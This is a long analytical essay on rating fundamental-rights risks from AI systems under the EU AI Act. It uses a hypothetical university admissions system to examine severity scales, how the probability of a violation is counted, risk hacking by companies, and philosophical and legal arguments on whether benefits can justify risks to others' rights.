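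The absurdity comes from using such sums as prices, which they were never meant to be. HSE's figure was a guide to how much to spend on everyone's safety. Bindl had asked for €400 for the transfer, and the court thought it fair compensation for one person's uncertainty. Using these sums as prices also brings back the problem with counting only damage, since the company would owe nothing to an applicant who never finds out about a secret profile.

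Fines are an alternative measure of severity, since they punish the breach and don't depend on what any one person suffered. The GDPR sets a maximum of €10 million or 2% of a company's annual turnover for some breaches, such as failing to meet organisational duties. For others, such as breaches of people's data rights, the maximum is €20 million or 4%. Malgieri and Santos treat this as evidence that lawmakers consider the second group more serious. It doesn't show that they are exactly twice as serious, because fines also reflect blame and the need to deter large companies.

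The same financial loss also harms some people more than others because, as Malgieri and Santos point out, its effect depends on a person's income and savings. If a university charges a €100 application fee with no intention of considering the applicant fairly, the loss would be an annoyance for one family but would use up another's food money for a week.

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it stated that effects on fundamental rights could not be valued in money. Four years later, a court ordered it to pay €400 for one such effect. The two positions are compatible. A judge has to name a sum, because otherwise the claimant gets nothing, but doesn't have to believe that the sum measures the wrong.

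### Rights without a common unit

Some philosophers think the search for a unit is bound to fail. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A simple test is to make one option slightly worse. Suppose an assessor can't say whether the secret profile or the five-point deduction is more severe. If the two were equally severe, a six-point deduction, which is clearly worse than a five-point one, would be more severe than the profile. But most people who couldn't rank the first pair can't rank the new pair either, so the profile and the five-point deduction are not equally severe.

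A method that gives every interference a numerical severity score ranks every pair, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. This is a problem for pairs where no ranking is true.

Ruth Chang accepts that such values lack a common unit but denies that this makes them incomparable. Some comparisons across values are easy. A deduction of a hundredth of a point from one applicant's score is plainly less severe than a secret medical profile of every applicant. The deduction could then grow in tiny steps, and spread to one applicant after another, until all 300 lose five points. Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that no such step could make two comparable things incomparable. If so, the profile and the final deduction are still comparable, although neither is worse and they aren't equal. Chang calls such pairs "on a par". John Broome's simpler explanation is that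 "more severe than" is vague, as "bald" is, and some pairs are borderline cases.

The company doesn't need to settle this dispute. Under all three views, it can say that a grave interference with one right is worse than a trivial interference with another, but more careful measurement won't establish how the profile ranks against the deduction. The company also can't avoid the difficulty by ranking every physical injury above every interference with a right. In a 2024 case about stolen data, the EU's Court of Justice held that physical injury is not by its nature more serious than non-material damage.

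Interferences with the same right can be roughly ranked without a common unit of severity. For example, an assessor can judge that filming someone at home is worse than filming them in a crowd without measuring how much worse. An assessor can go further, without assigning weights to different aspects of severity, by using a dominance rule: one interference is more severe than another if it is worse in at least one respect and no better in any other.

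Such a rule can rank only some pairs of interferences. If the assessor rates gravity and effort on four levels each, there are 16 possible combinations and 120 pairs of different combinations. Dominance ranks 84 of these pairs, or 70%. If the assessor adds the number of people as a third rating, also on four levels, there are 64 combinations and 2,016 pairs, of which dominance ranks 936, or 46%. The proportion for real interferences is probably higher, because the ratings tend to rise together. Malgieri and Santos observe, for example, that greater impacts are often harder to remedy.

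The remaining pairs include ordinary cases. Guessing whether one applicant has depression is a more serious interference than guessing the favourite sports of 20,000 applicants, but it affects fewer people. Both interfere with the right to privacy. To rank them, the company has to decide how many mild interferences outweigh a serious one, which sets an exchange rate like the one implicit in the LoanLens average. The philosophical objection therefore also applies to comparisons within a single right, although it is strongest for comparisons between rights.

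Four broad levels for each right work better here than a score out of 100, because "high" for privacy and "high" for non-discrimination need not be equally severe. The drawback is that a company with two "high" ratings and the budget to fix one problem can't use the ratings to choose between them. Courts face a similar choice when two rights conflict, and the legal theorist Robert Alexy has proposed a formula that grades interferences as light, moderate or serious.

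### Do people agree?

A scale without a unit could still work if people placed the same interferences at the same levels. Rossi, Waite, Bose and Berk asked adults in Baltimore to rate the seriousness of 140 crimes (*The Seriousness of Crimes*, 1974). Black and white people, men and women, and people with more and less education largely ranked the crimes in the same order. This suggests that people who share a legal system and a culture can agree on how to rank wrongs even when those wrongs have little in common.

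Agreement about severity is weaker across countries. *Understanding International Perceptions of the Severity of Harmful Content Online* (Jiang, Scheuerman, Fiesler and Brubaker, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries. Ratings rose in a similar pattern in every country, with the worst content rated far above the rest, but people in different countries disagreed significantly about which content was worse. A company that sells the same admissions system in several countries could therefore need different severity ratings for each.

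Neither study asked trained assessors to rate interferences by an AI system. Rijo reports that the Catalan authority's model has been used in four real cases, and Mantelero's university concluded from them that assessors could do without long checklists. This is evidence that the method is practical. To test its reliability, the authority would have to have several teams assess the same case independently, as researchers did with the water managers and the airline investigators.

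If the teams' ratings differed, the remedy would depend on the reason. Suppose one assessor rates the secret profile "medium" because they believe admissions staff never see it, and another rates it "very high" because they believe staff do. They disagree about a fact, and they can settle it by checking the server's access records. The nurses who split over the mislabelled specimen may also have disagreed partly about facts.

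Now suppose the records show that nobody has read the profile, and both assessors accept this. One still rates the interference "very high" because a university should not guess at its applicants' mental health. The other rates it "low" because it had no consequences. They disagree about values, so more evidence about the server won't settle the matter. The company can only choose a position, write down its reasons before the next assessment and apply that position to every similar case.

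Assessors can disagree in a third way even when they agree on the facts and the values. They may think severity depends on how people experience an interference, but disagree about whose experience counts. Suppose that, once the deduction becomes public, the 300 volunteers rate it 4 on a four-level scale and the other 19,700 applicants rate it 1. The average is 1.045, barely above the minimum. An assessor who asks society at large will report a trivial interference, while one who asks the volunteers will report the most severe one possible.

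Malgieri and Santos want assessors to record the views of society, the group and the individual separately, with particular attention to groups that have been marginalised. Separate records at least keep the majority's view from obscuring those of the group and the individual. They also cite the European Court of Human Rights, which considers both the applicant's own perception and what is objectively at stake.

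However, the people affected can be mistaken. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, which Malgieri and Santos quote, describes users who believe a social media platform is suppressing their posts when the posts are merely unpopular. Other users feel safe because a platform promises to anonymise their data, unaware that the anonymisation is faulty. The institute concludes that assessors should consider perceptions but not treat them as decisive. Malgieri and Santos suggest that social scientists could check whether a group's perception is reasonable, although they warn that "scientific expertise" can disguise a political choice.

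A more practical obstacle is that the company has to make its assessment before the system goes into use, when nobody knows who the 300 will be. The company can only ask people who resemble them, and to choose those people it must already suspect that volunteers from group B are the ones with something to lose.

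## How should the probability of a violation be counted?

Gasiola and colleagues show that rating probability is harder than it looks, because someone has to choose which event the probability refers to. Probability looks like the easier half of a risk rating because an error rate is only a number, while the company and the volunteers may never agree on how severe a biased score is.

They illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain might mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar past days. It might also mean that rain is 40% likely at any given moment, in which case a dry day would be very unusual. Or the forecaster may be sure it will rain, and expect the rain to cover about 40% of the region.

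### One error rate, several answers

Suppose the admissions company estimates that its system makes 1 wrongful rejection in 100,000 decisions. For one applicant, the risk looks negligible. But the university makes 20,000 decisions a year, and if each has a probability p of being a wrongful rejection, the chance of at least one in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 100,000 and n at 20,000, that comes to about 18%. The table also shows results for a much worse system, which makes 1 wrongful rejection in 200 decisions.

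| What the company counts | Error rate of 1 in 100,000 | Error rate of 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for a given applicant | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one case in a year | 18% | Practically 100% |
| Chance of at least one case in ten years | 86% | Practically 100% |
| Expected cases in a year | 0.2 | 100 |

On the pump company's probability bands, 1 in 100,000 is on the line between "occasional" and "remote", while 18% is well within "frequent". If the company rates a wrongful rejection as a "major" harm, it can move the risk from a "reject" cell to a "reduce" cell without changing the software, by stating the probability per decision instead of per year.

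The formula assumes that errors are independent, but software errors often occur together. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any year and wrongly rejects 200 people when it does. Each applicant's risk is still 1 in 100,000, and the expected number of cases is still 0.2 a year, but the chance of at least one case in a year drops from 18% to 0.1%. A company that looked only at that yearly chance would prefer the system that fails 200 people at once. Discrimination tends to produce clustered errors, since a model that has learned to undervalue a community association will do so for every applicant who volunteered there.

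The probability also depends on whom we count. Suppose the worse system's 100 wrongful rejections all fall on group B, and a fair ranking would have admitted 1,000 of that group's 4,000 applicants. The company could truthfully report an error in 1 in 200 decisions, in 1 in 40 decisions about group B applicants, or in 1 in 10 decisions about group B applicants who should have been admitted.

Small effects can also build up in one person. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly. On the admissions website, suppose a hesitant applicant sees 40 prompts for food science, each with a 1% chance of changing their mind. If the prompts work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33%, but an assessor who treats a single prompt as the event will record 1%.

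### When a probability becomes a count

With an error rate of 1 in 200, the company knows that its system will wrongly reject people every year, usually between 80 and 120, though it doesn't know which people. Each applicant faces a 0.5% probability of wrongful rejection, but a company that accepts this risk is accepting that it will wrongly reject about 100 people a year.

Safety regulators deal with this by using two limits. HSE has one for the yearly risk to an individual and another for the frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more people. The admissions company could likewise limit both an applicant's chance of a wrongful rejection and the expected number of wrongful rejections per year. A system used by one small college might meet the yearly limit but exceed the individual one, while a very accurate system used across a continent might meet the individual limit but exceed the yearly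 one.

If the company treats probability as a count, it can easily count the same people twice. Under the UN principles, an impact is already more severe when it affects more people. If the company also rates probability as the chance that anybody is wrongly rejected, a large pool of applicants raises both the severity and probability ratings. Mantelero instead combines exposure with probability, which avoids this double counting as long as "probability" means the chance for one person.

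When a violation is certain, as with the lack of any way to contest decisions, the probability column adds no information. The company still has to judge how serious the violation is and whether anything justifies it.

Uncertainty about the law differs from uncertainty about how the system behaves. The company knows that the secret guesses about depression cover all 20,000 applicants. Suppose its lawyers see a 30% chance that a court would find a violation. Multiplying 20,000 by 30% gives 6,000 violations, but if all the guesses raise the same legal question, the court will find either 20,000 violations or none. The engineers also cannot lower the 30% by testing the software, because the doubt is about what the law means.

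### Looking and finding nothing

A wrongful rejection looks like any other rejection, whereas a patient who receives too much morphine shows symptoms, and the pump may record the rate. Suppose the worse system wrongly rejects 100 people, of whom four complain and one wins. A company that counts only upheld complaints will report an error rate of 1 in 20,000, a hundredth of the true rate.

Better evidence costs money. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor may have to go through billions of records, run simulations, or trace effects far beyond the first decision, such as the effects of a CV-scoring tool on society. Small companies will struggle to pay for this. Some events are also so rare or so new that there are no cases to count.

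The admissions company could ask a panel to re-read a sample of applications and decide which ones a fair process would have accepted. The panel's members may disagree, whereas the pump's engineers wouldn't disagree about a mistyped dose. If the panel agrees that the sample contains no wrongful rejections, what probability should the company enter?

Gasiola and colleagues describe several ways to estimate the probability of a violation. A frequentist, who treats probability as the frequency of past cases, may enter zero if there are no recorded violations. A Bayesian starts from a prior estimate and adjusts it to the evidence, so the result stays above zero. A cautious assessor can use an upper confidence bound. If the panel finds no errors in a sample, this bound is the error rate at which it would find none only 5% of the time. The table gives all three estimates for samples of different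 sizes. For the Bayesian estimate, the prior treats every possible error rate as equally likely.

| Applications re-read, no errors found | Frequency | Bayesian estimate | Upper bound | Chance of finding no errors if the true rate is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.5% | 14% | 90% |
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.3% | 1% | 22% |

Even a panel that re-reads 300 applications has a 22% chance of missing a problem that affects 100 people a year. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000, the panel would need to re-read about 300,000 applications, all that the university receives in 15 years, without finding an error. A company that advertises such a low rate can hardly have observed it, so it is relying on assumptions about its model.

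### Risk hacking

A company can engage in what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking, choosing whichever interpretation of risk suits it, without lying. "One wrongful rejection per 100,000 decisions" and "an 18% chance of a wrongful rejection this year" can both be true of the same system, and the company can report whichever it prefers.

In their main example, a company adopts the frequentist reading and then deliberately collects little data. The table shows why this benefits the company. If the true rate is 1 in 200, a panel that reads 20 applications will probably find nothing, and the company can report zero. Reporting the upper bound reverses the incentive, because a company that reads only 20 applications and finds nothing has to report 14%. A regulator worried about risk hacking could do much to prevent it just by requiring companies to report the upper bound.

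Gasiola and colleagues recommend the broader remedy of requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would stop a company from reporting the 1 in 100,000 without the 18%. But it wouldn't establish which of the two has to be low enough, and a company with four figures can still argue from the most favourable one. The acceptability criterion therefore has to specify the event, the period, the group of people and the limit before the assessment begins.

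A company can also make its risk look smaller by dividing the system into modules. If one module reads transcripts, another scores personal statements and a third merges the results, the company might argue that no single module makes the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would prevent this by treating modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

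Companies can also leave violations out of the count unintentionally. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many people who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. A company without this knowledge may report no violations because nobody thought to look for them.

### Multiplying

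Since the AI Act doesn't say how to combine probability with severity, Gasiola and colleagues compare several methods. The most straightforward, expected risk, works like the expected loss that Cox used to test matrices, except that it covers every harmful event together:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

P(E) is the probability of a harmful event, s(E) is its severity, and Σ means the assessor multiplies the two for each event and adds up the results. If a wrongful rejection has a severity of 7, the system with 100 cases a year has an expected risk of 700 from that harm.

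This method largely removes the problem of choosing an event, an advantage its critics could give it more credit for. The better system's expected risk is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 a year whether the assessor adds up single decisions or whole months, and whether the errors come one at a time or 200 at once. The company still has to include everyone affected and state the period.

Gasiola and colleagues point out that expected risk gives too little weight to harms that are grave but improbable. Suppose the company rates severity from 1 to 10. A public leak of the guesses about depression is rated 10 and has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, so its expected risk is 0.001. A late reply to an applicant's email is rated 1 and has a probability of 1 in 10, so its expected risk is 0.1, a hundred times that of the leak.

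Part of the blind spot comes from the severity scale. When severity stops at 10, the gravest harm can count for at most ten times as much as the mildest, so it ranks below the mildest whenever it is more than ten times less probable. A defender of expected risk can argue that the leak should therefore have a higher severity. At 100,000, the leak would score 10 and the late reply would no longer matter. But the defender then needs a reason for choosing 100,000 over 1,000, and severity of this kind has no agreed unit from which to derive one.

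### Balancing

Gasiola and colleagues think the Act requires more than multiplying probability by severity. They describe a balancing analysis with four inputs: the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what that regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. Lawmakers then choose the least strict category in which the risk is acceptable after this balancing.

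This explains rules that expected risk can't explain. The Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons. A camera that monitors a driver for distress may be as intrusive as one that monitors a cashier for boredom, so the difference in how the Act treats them has to come from their purpose.

Balancing risks against benefits changes little about how probability is counted, though. It starts from the expected risk, so it keeps the assessor's choices about the event, the missing data and the severity scale. A generous estimate of the benefits may then hide any error in them. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) at least separates the two judgements, determining the size of the risk from likelihood and severity before weighing it against the benefits.

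### Starting with severity

A regulator who takes a severity-first approach rates how bad each harm would be, sets aside those below a threshold, and then estimates the probability of the rest. The leak is therefore considered however unlikely it is, while the late reply is set aside.

If the regulator applied fixed cut-offs for severity and probability, the order would make no difference, because the same harms would pass both. The order matters when the first step determines which harms anyone examines later. Suppose the company can study only two of four harms. From most to least severe, they are the leak, biased rejections, steered course choices and late replies, and a rough guess at probability reverses that order. If the company starts with severity, it studies the leak and the biased rejections. Starting with probability would lead it to study the late replies and the steered course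 choices instead, so it would never examine the bias.

ISO already allows manufacturers to judge risk by severity alone for software faults whose probability nobody can estimate. The admissions company often can't estimate the probability of violations that victims rarely notice, either.

Rating severity first can also miss mild harms that accumulate. If the company rates the severity of a single prompt for food science, it will discard the prompt before anyone works out that 40 of them change the minds of one in three applicants. The company has to define the event before it rates severity, and for these prompts the event should be the whole application process.

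### Does the AI Act put severity first?

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach, which they would combine with balancing. Their best evidence is the ban on police use of real-time facial recognition and similar identification systems in public places. Outside its exceptions, the ban does not depend on an estimate of how often the system would harm someone. They also note that every use on the Act's high-risk list could have severe effects.

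Other parts of the Act fit less well. A recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents* bases the high-risk category on "both the severity of the possible harm and its probability of occurrence", and doesn't put either first. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities covers only systems that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues treat the likelihood as a secondary check, but a system has to meet the conditions on both severity and likelihood, so the order in which they are checked doesn't change the result.

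The European Union's new bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, are a harder test, because this is some of the gravest material AI can produce. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). If a provider doesn't intend its system to produce such material, the ban applies only when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards can be adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood that the system will produce the material.

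Severity explains why lawmakers singled out this material, which supports Gasiola and colleagues, but it doesn't settle which image generators are illegal. Lawmakers accepted that a lawful generator may occasionally produce even child sexual abuse material, and gave no figure for how often. They also chose which event counts by requiring the output to be "reproducible", which means more than one freak result. Over billions of images, at least one prohibited picture may be close to certain, so a ban triggered by a single case could have covered almost any popular generator.

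Gasiola and colleagues also suggest that a system on the high-risk list may leave the category if its interferences turn out to be improbable. But according to the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the relevant rules, a listed system can leave only if it does one of four kinds of limited task, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment. A system that profiles people, which in EU law means using their personal data to evaluate them automatically, can never leave. The admissions system ranks applicants by evaluating their records and statements, so it would stay in the high-risk category even if the company could prove an error rate of 1 in 100,000.

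This also limits what a company can gain from risk hacking when it classifies its system. A flattering error rate helps little at that stage, and the company will be more tempted to describe a ranking as merely preparatory. The rate becomes useful later, when the provider has to judge under Article 9 whether the residual risk is acceptable. For that judgment, the Act defines risk only as a "combination" of probability and severity, so the company may have good reasons to start with severity but will have to supply them itself.

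## Can benefits to some justify risks to the rights of others?

After rating a risk, the admissions company may want to argue, as the pump company did, that the system's benefits outweigh it. But with the pump, the patient who risked an overdose also got the pain relief. The admissions system saves the university money and cuts the wait for a decision from three months to three weeks, but the only benefit to an applicant it wrongly rejects is the shorter wait.

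Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, first asks who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. One person can have several of these roles, and some combinations are ethically problematic. A patient who agrees to use a pump has all three roles. In university admissions, the university decides and benefits, while the applicants bear the risk.

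Someone might therefore argue that the company may not weigh benefits at all:

1. The people whose rights a system puts at risk get nothing from it.
2. A benefit to one person cannot make up for a violation of another person's rights.
3. Exposing someone to a risk of a violation wrongs them just as a violation would.
4. Therefore, no benefit can justify a risk to anyone's rights.

If this argument is right, the company has to eliminate every risk to rights or withdraw its product. Each premise is partly true but has exceptions.

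### Do the people at risk get nothing?

A patient whom the pump kills also gets little from it. The pump was defensible because it offered each patient a good prospect before treatment. Applicants also have prospects when they apply, since none of them knows whom the system will wrongly reject and all of them would like a quick answer.

Whether the system improves their prospects depends on what it replaces. Suppose staff used to read the applications and wrongly rejected 150 people a year, with the mistakes spread evenly. The system wrongly rejects fewer people, but all of them are in group B.

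| Wrongful rejections per year | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (16,000 applicants) | 120 (0.75%) | 0 |
| Group B (4,000 applicants) | 30 (0.75%) | 100 (2.5%) |
| Total | 150 | 100 |

Applicants from group A get faster and fairer decisions. Applicants from group B also get faster decisions, but their risk of a wrongful rejection more than triples. They can't opt out without giving up on the university.

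### The case for adding up

An assessor who adds up the consequences for everyone would probably approve the system. The best argument for doing so is based on rights rather than speed. The 120 applicants from group A whom staff wrongly rejected also had a right to fair consideration, and if the university keeps its old procedure to protect group B, it wrongs 50 more people every year. Someone who believes that benefits can never make up for a violation needs to explain what the university should do when every available procedure violates somebody's rights.

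An assessor who adds up harms can still count discrimination as worse than accidental error. The staff wrongly rejected 150 applicants by accident, while the system wrongly rejects 100 because of bias. If a biased rejection is more than one and a half times as bad as an accidental one, the system does more harm and the university should keep the staff. The assessor has to put a figure on how much worse discrimination is, but someone who refuses to name a figure and still chooses a procedure makes a similar judgement without showing it.

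A defender of this view can also point out that roads, hospitals and power stations all endanger some people to benefit others. Most people lose a little from some of these risks and gain a lot from the rest, so banning them all would leave nearly everyone worse off.

The problem with adding up benefits and harms across people is that, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. Dougherty, in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, quotes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which a worker has fallen onto electric cables in a television studio and is in agony. Turning off the power would make billions of viewers miss the climax of the World Cup final. If small pleasures add up without limit, the enjoyment of enough viewers would justify leaving the worker there.

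Adding up risks also ignores how they are distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so someone who minimises expected deaths must choose the first. By the same reasoning, a university that minimised wrongful rejections would concentrate them on one small group if that reduced the total by even one.

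HSE avoids this result by capping the risk to any individual. The admissions company could do the same, but it would need a reason for the cap other than the total good or harm.

### Is a risk already a wrong?

Robert Nozick believed that individuals have rights that strictly limit what others may do to them, and he found it hard to explain how those rights apply to risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), he asks why we should forbid any risky act if the person who does it compensates the victims.

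Nozick first argues that compensation for an injury doesn't cover the fear of it. Suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, enough to cover the injury completely. You would still spend the month afraid. If such conduct were legal, even people who were never attacked would live in fear, without compensation. Nozick adds that paying only for the damage lets the risk-taker keep all the gains of an exchange, when a victim asked beforehand might have bargained for a share.

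Forbidding every risk that the people exposed haven't agreed to would be no better. A railway can't get permission from everyone who might walk near the track. Nozick observes that running trains may endanger a passer-by as much as forcing them to play Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. Society might allow the trains and forbid the game because trains are more valuable, but then the decision again depends on benefits.

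It is hard to justify any particular limit on expected harm, probability multiplied by severity, above which an act violates someone's rights. In the tradition of natural rights that Nozick defends, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying property worth £10,000 also has an expected cost of a penny, so a limit set there would forbid a great deal of ordinary life, and Nozick could find no principled place for a higher one. He suggested that the line might have to come from considerations other than probability, but said that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of that kind.

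Compensation is especially weak in the admissions case, because the university can't pay victims whom it can't identify. It could pay every applicant from group B a small sum for the extra risk, an option Nozick also considers for risks in general. But this would amount to paying applicants for permission to discriminate against them without giving them a chance to refuse.

In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) asks whether people have a claim, meaning a right against someone in particular, not to be put at risk. She imagines a man who clears his land by throwing a log onto the public highway. Another man, who walks to work along the highway, sees the log and steps around it. If every risk of harm infringed a claim, throwing the log would have infringed the walker's claim, and also that of somebody in Hong Kong who might conceivably have flown in that day and tripped.

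Restricting the claim to high risks does not help much. Thomson asks how high a risk must be to count as high, and points out that the walker could have ended up with a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck. With several possible harms, there is no single size of risk to compare with a limit. The admissions company has the same difficulty when one biased score could lead to a lost scholarship, a lost place or no loss at all.

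Thomson concludes that imposing a risk can be wrong without infringing anyone's claim. If I play Russian roulette on you while you sleep and the chamber is empty, I have not harmed you, but I have acted wrongly because I exposed you to a high risk without justification. Throwing the log onto the road was wrong mainly because it was illegal, and the law exists partly because the danger would grow quickly if everyone could dump logs there.

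Other philosophers think that rights can cover risks. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, starts by observing that imposing some risks requires the consent of the person exposed, while imposing others does not. The usual objection is that a right against all risk would forbid driving, cooking and most other activities. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two replies. The first is that a risk below some threshold violates no right. The second is that the right exists but is not absolute, so a person may sometimes infringe it with good reason.

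Whichever side is right, exposing someone to a small risk of a violation is not the same as violating their rights, and benefits can sometimes justify it. But a company can't use this to excuse everything it calls a risk. If the system marks down all 4,000 applicants from group B, the biased treatment is certain, and only its effect on each applicant's place is uncertain. Likewise, the website interferes with an applicant's privacy as soon as it secretly guesses whether they have depression, so the interference is not merely a risk.

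### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's own solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from a "prima facie" right not to be exposed to risk by other people, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Social life would be impossible if the right could never be overridden, so Hansson has to explain when an exception is legitimate.

Hansson's criterion allows people to expose someone to a risk when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking, shared across society, that leaves that person better off. The justification is exchange. You may drive through my town, which puts me in some danger, because I may drive through yours, and we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk, as when one lives near a factory and another near an airport.

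This test is stricter than adding up everyone's benefits and harms, because a system has to work to the advantage of each person exposed. It is more permissive than a ban, because nobody has to consent to each risk separately. The staff's mistakes might pass, because every applicant faced the same 0.75% risk and a university that was not allowed to make any mistakes could not admit anyone. The biased system fails, because applicants from group B bear all the wrongful rejections while everyone shares the benefits. If the company removed the bias and the remaining 100 mistakes fell evenly on both groups, each applicant would face a 0.5% risk, lower than the 0.75% risk with the staff, and the system would have a much stronger case.

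The criterion depends on what counts as the "system". The university might reply that group B also benefits from its scholarships, its hospital and the taxes its graduates pay. With a wide enough view of society, almost any injustice could be treated as part of an arrangement that benefits its victims overall. To prevent this, an assessor could require the benefit to come from the activity that creates the risk, unless there is a real exchange between activities. Driving meets this condition easily because drivers and pedestrians are often the same people, whereas applicants do not rank the university in return.

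### Before the event or after it

Scanlon's contractualism also requires a justification to each person. An act is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that only individual complaints count, so a million people who would each suffer a headache can't combine their complaints to outweigh that of one person who would die. A contractualist would therefore turn off the power in the television studio.

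Risk makes the theory harder to apply, since a person's complaint may look small before the event and large afterwards. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that we should judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. Rüger recounts Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines, and puts a child's well-being at 10 in full health, 8 with one paralysed leg and 0 in death.

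| Vaccine | What it does | Prospect for a child beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one leg | 8 for everyone |
| 2 | Gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 for everyone |
| 3 | Leaves 999,000 in full health, but cannot save 1,000 children whose names are known | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

About 1,000 children die with vaccine 2, as many as with vaccine 3. Someone who looks only at complaints after the event rejects both vaccines, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Frick prefers vaccine 2 because a doctor who cared only about one child, Ann, would choose it for her, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. With vaccine 2, the government can tell each family that it did what was best for their child, given what anyone knew, but it could not say this to the families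 of the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 is certain to fail.

Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it because it makes too much depend on whether anyone knows the victims' names. In one of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of thick glass, disfiguring the hostages with flying debris and reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists agree that you should save Zeta if you can see that she is in the ordinary box.

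Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's prospect is then about 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he injures 25. Frick's method therefore requires you to let him kill, although the number of people and the injuries they face have not changed. Rüger argues that the method adds up small benefits to 25 people and lets the total outweigh a death, which is what contractualism was supposed to prevent.

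This objection matters for the admissions company because it can often choose whether the boxes are opaque. If the company never tests its model by group, it can quote the overall error rate of 0.5% to every applicant. A test would reveal the 2.5% risk in group B, and a closer look might show that the victims are mostly volunteers for one community association. If the system is judged beforehand, each test makes it harder to justify, which gives the company another reason to collect little data.

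Rüger quotes Frick as saying that a government may act without finding out who the victims are when there are "justifiable limits on the resources" it can spend on the search. By that standard, a company that could cheaply test how its model affects different groups can't use its ignorance of those effects as a justification. An assessor who judges people's prospects beforehand should therefore consider both the information the company has and the information it could reasonably have obtained.

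One drawback of judging only the outcome is that it gives the university no reason to prefer fewer mistakes, unless numbers can break ties. A wrongly rejected applicant loses the same place whether 99 others are wrongly rejected or 149. Scanlon judged principles by their outcomes but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article. Rüger recommends an amended form of the approach Scanlon gave up, and *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that it is still viable.

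Frick's method at least gives a clear answer when the company has the figures for each group. The system raises an applicant's risk by 1.75 percentage points in group B, while keeping the staff leaves an applicant in group A with a risk 0.75 points higher than under the system. Group B has the stronger complaint, so the university should not adopt the system, even though it makes fewer mistakes in total. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* discusses routine activities whose risks, unlike those of vaccine 2, cannot be divided into identical gambles for everyone. Ranking applicants every year is one of these activities.

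### How courts weigh

Although philosophers disagree about when one person's right must give way, judges already have a procedure for deciding. Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union sets the conditions for limiting a right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, explains these conditions in its *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures that limit the fundamental rights* (2019).

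Suppose the university wants to use the website's guesses about depression to offer applicants help before they enrol. The steps come in a fixed order, and a measure that fails any of them is unlawful.

The limit on the right must have a basis in law, and people must be able to find that law and foresee how it will affect them. A secret profile that no law authorises fails this requirement, even if it helps many applicants. Parliament could, however, pass a law that openly allows the guesses.

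The measure must also respect the essence of the right, which no benefit can justify taking away. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that legislation giving public authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. It also held that a law giving people no legal remedy to see or correct data about themselves does not respect the essence of the right to judicial protection. The essence works like HSE's upper limits, except that judges define it by what a measure does to the right, not by a probability. The university's guesses might leave the essence intact if they are narrow in scope and applicants can challenge them.

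Next, the measure must pursue an aim of general interest or protect the rights of others. Protecting students' health qualifies. Saving staff time is a weaker reason, but a company might invoke its freedom to conduct a business, which is a Charter right. The pump company, by contrast, could not count its profits as a benefit.

Next, the measure must be necessary. If the university could reach the same applicants by emailing everyone an offer of support, it doesn't need to guess who is depressed, and the measure fails before anyone weighs its benefits against the intrusion. Many AI systems that look attractive in a comparison of total costs and benefits could fail at this step, because a less intrusive design would do nearly as much good.

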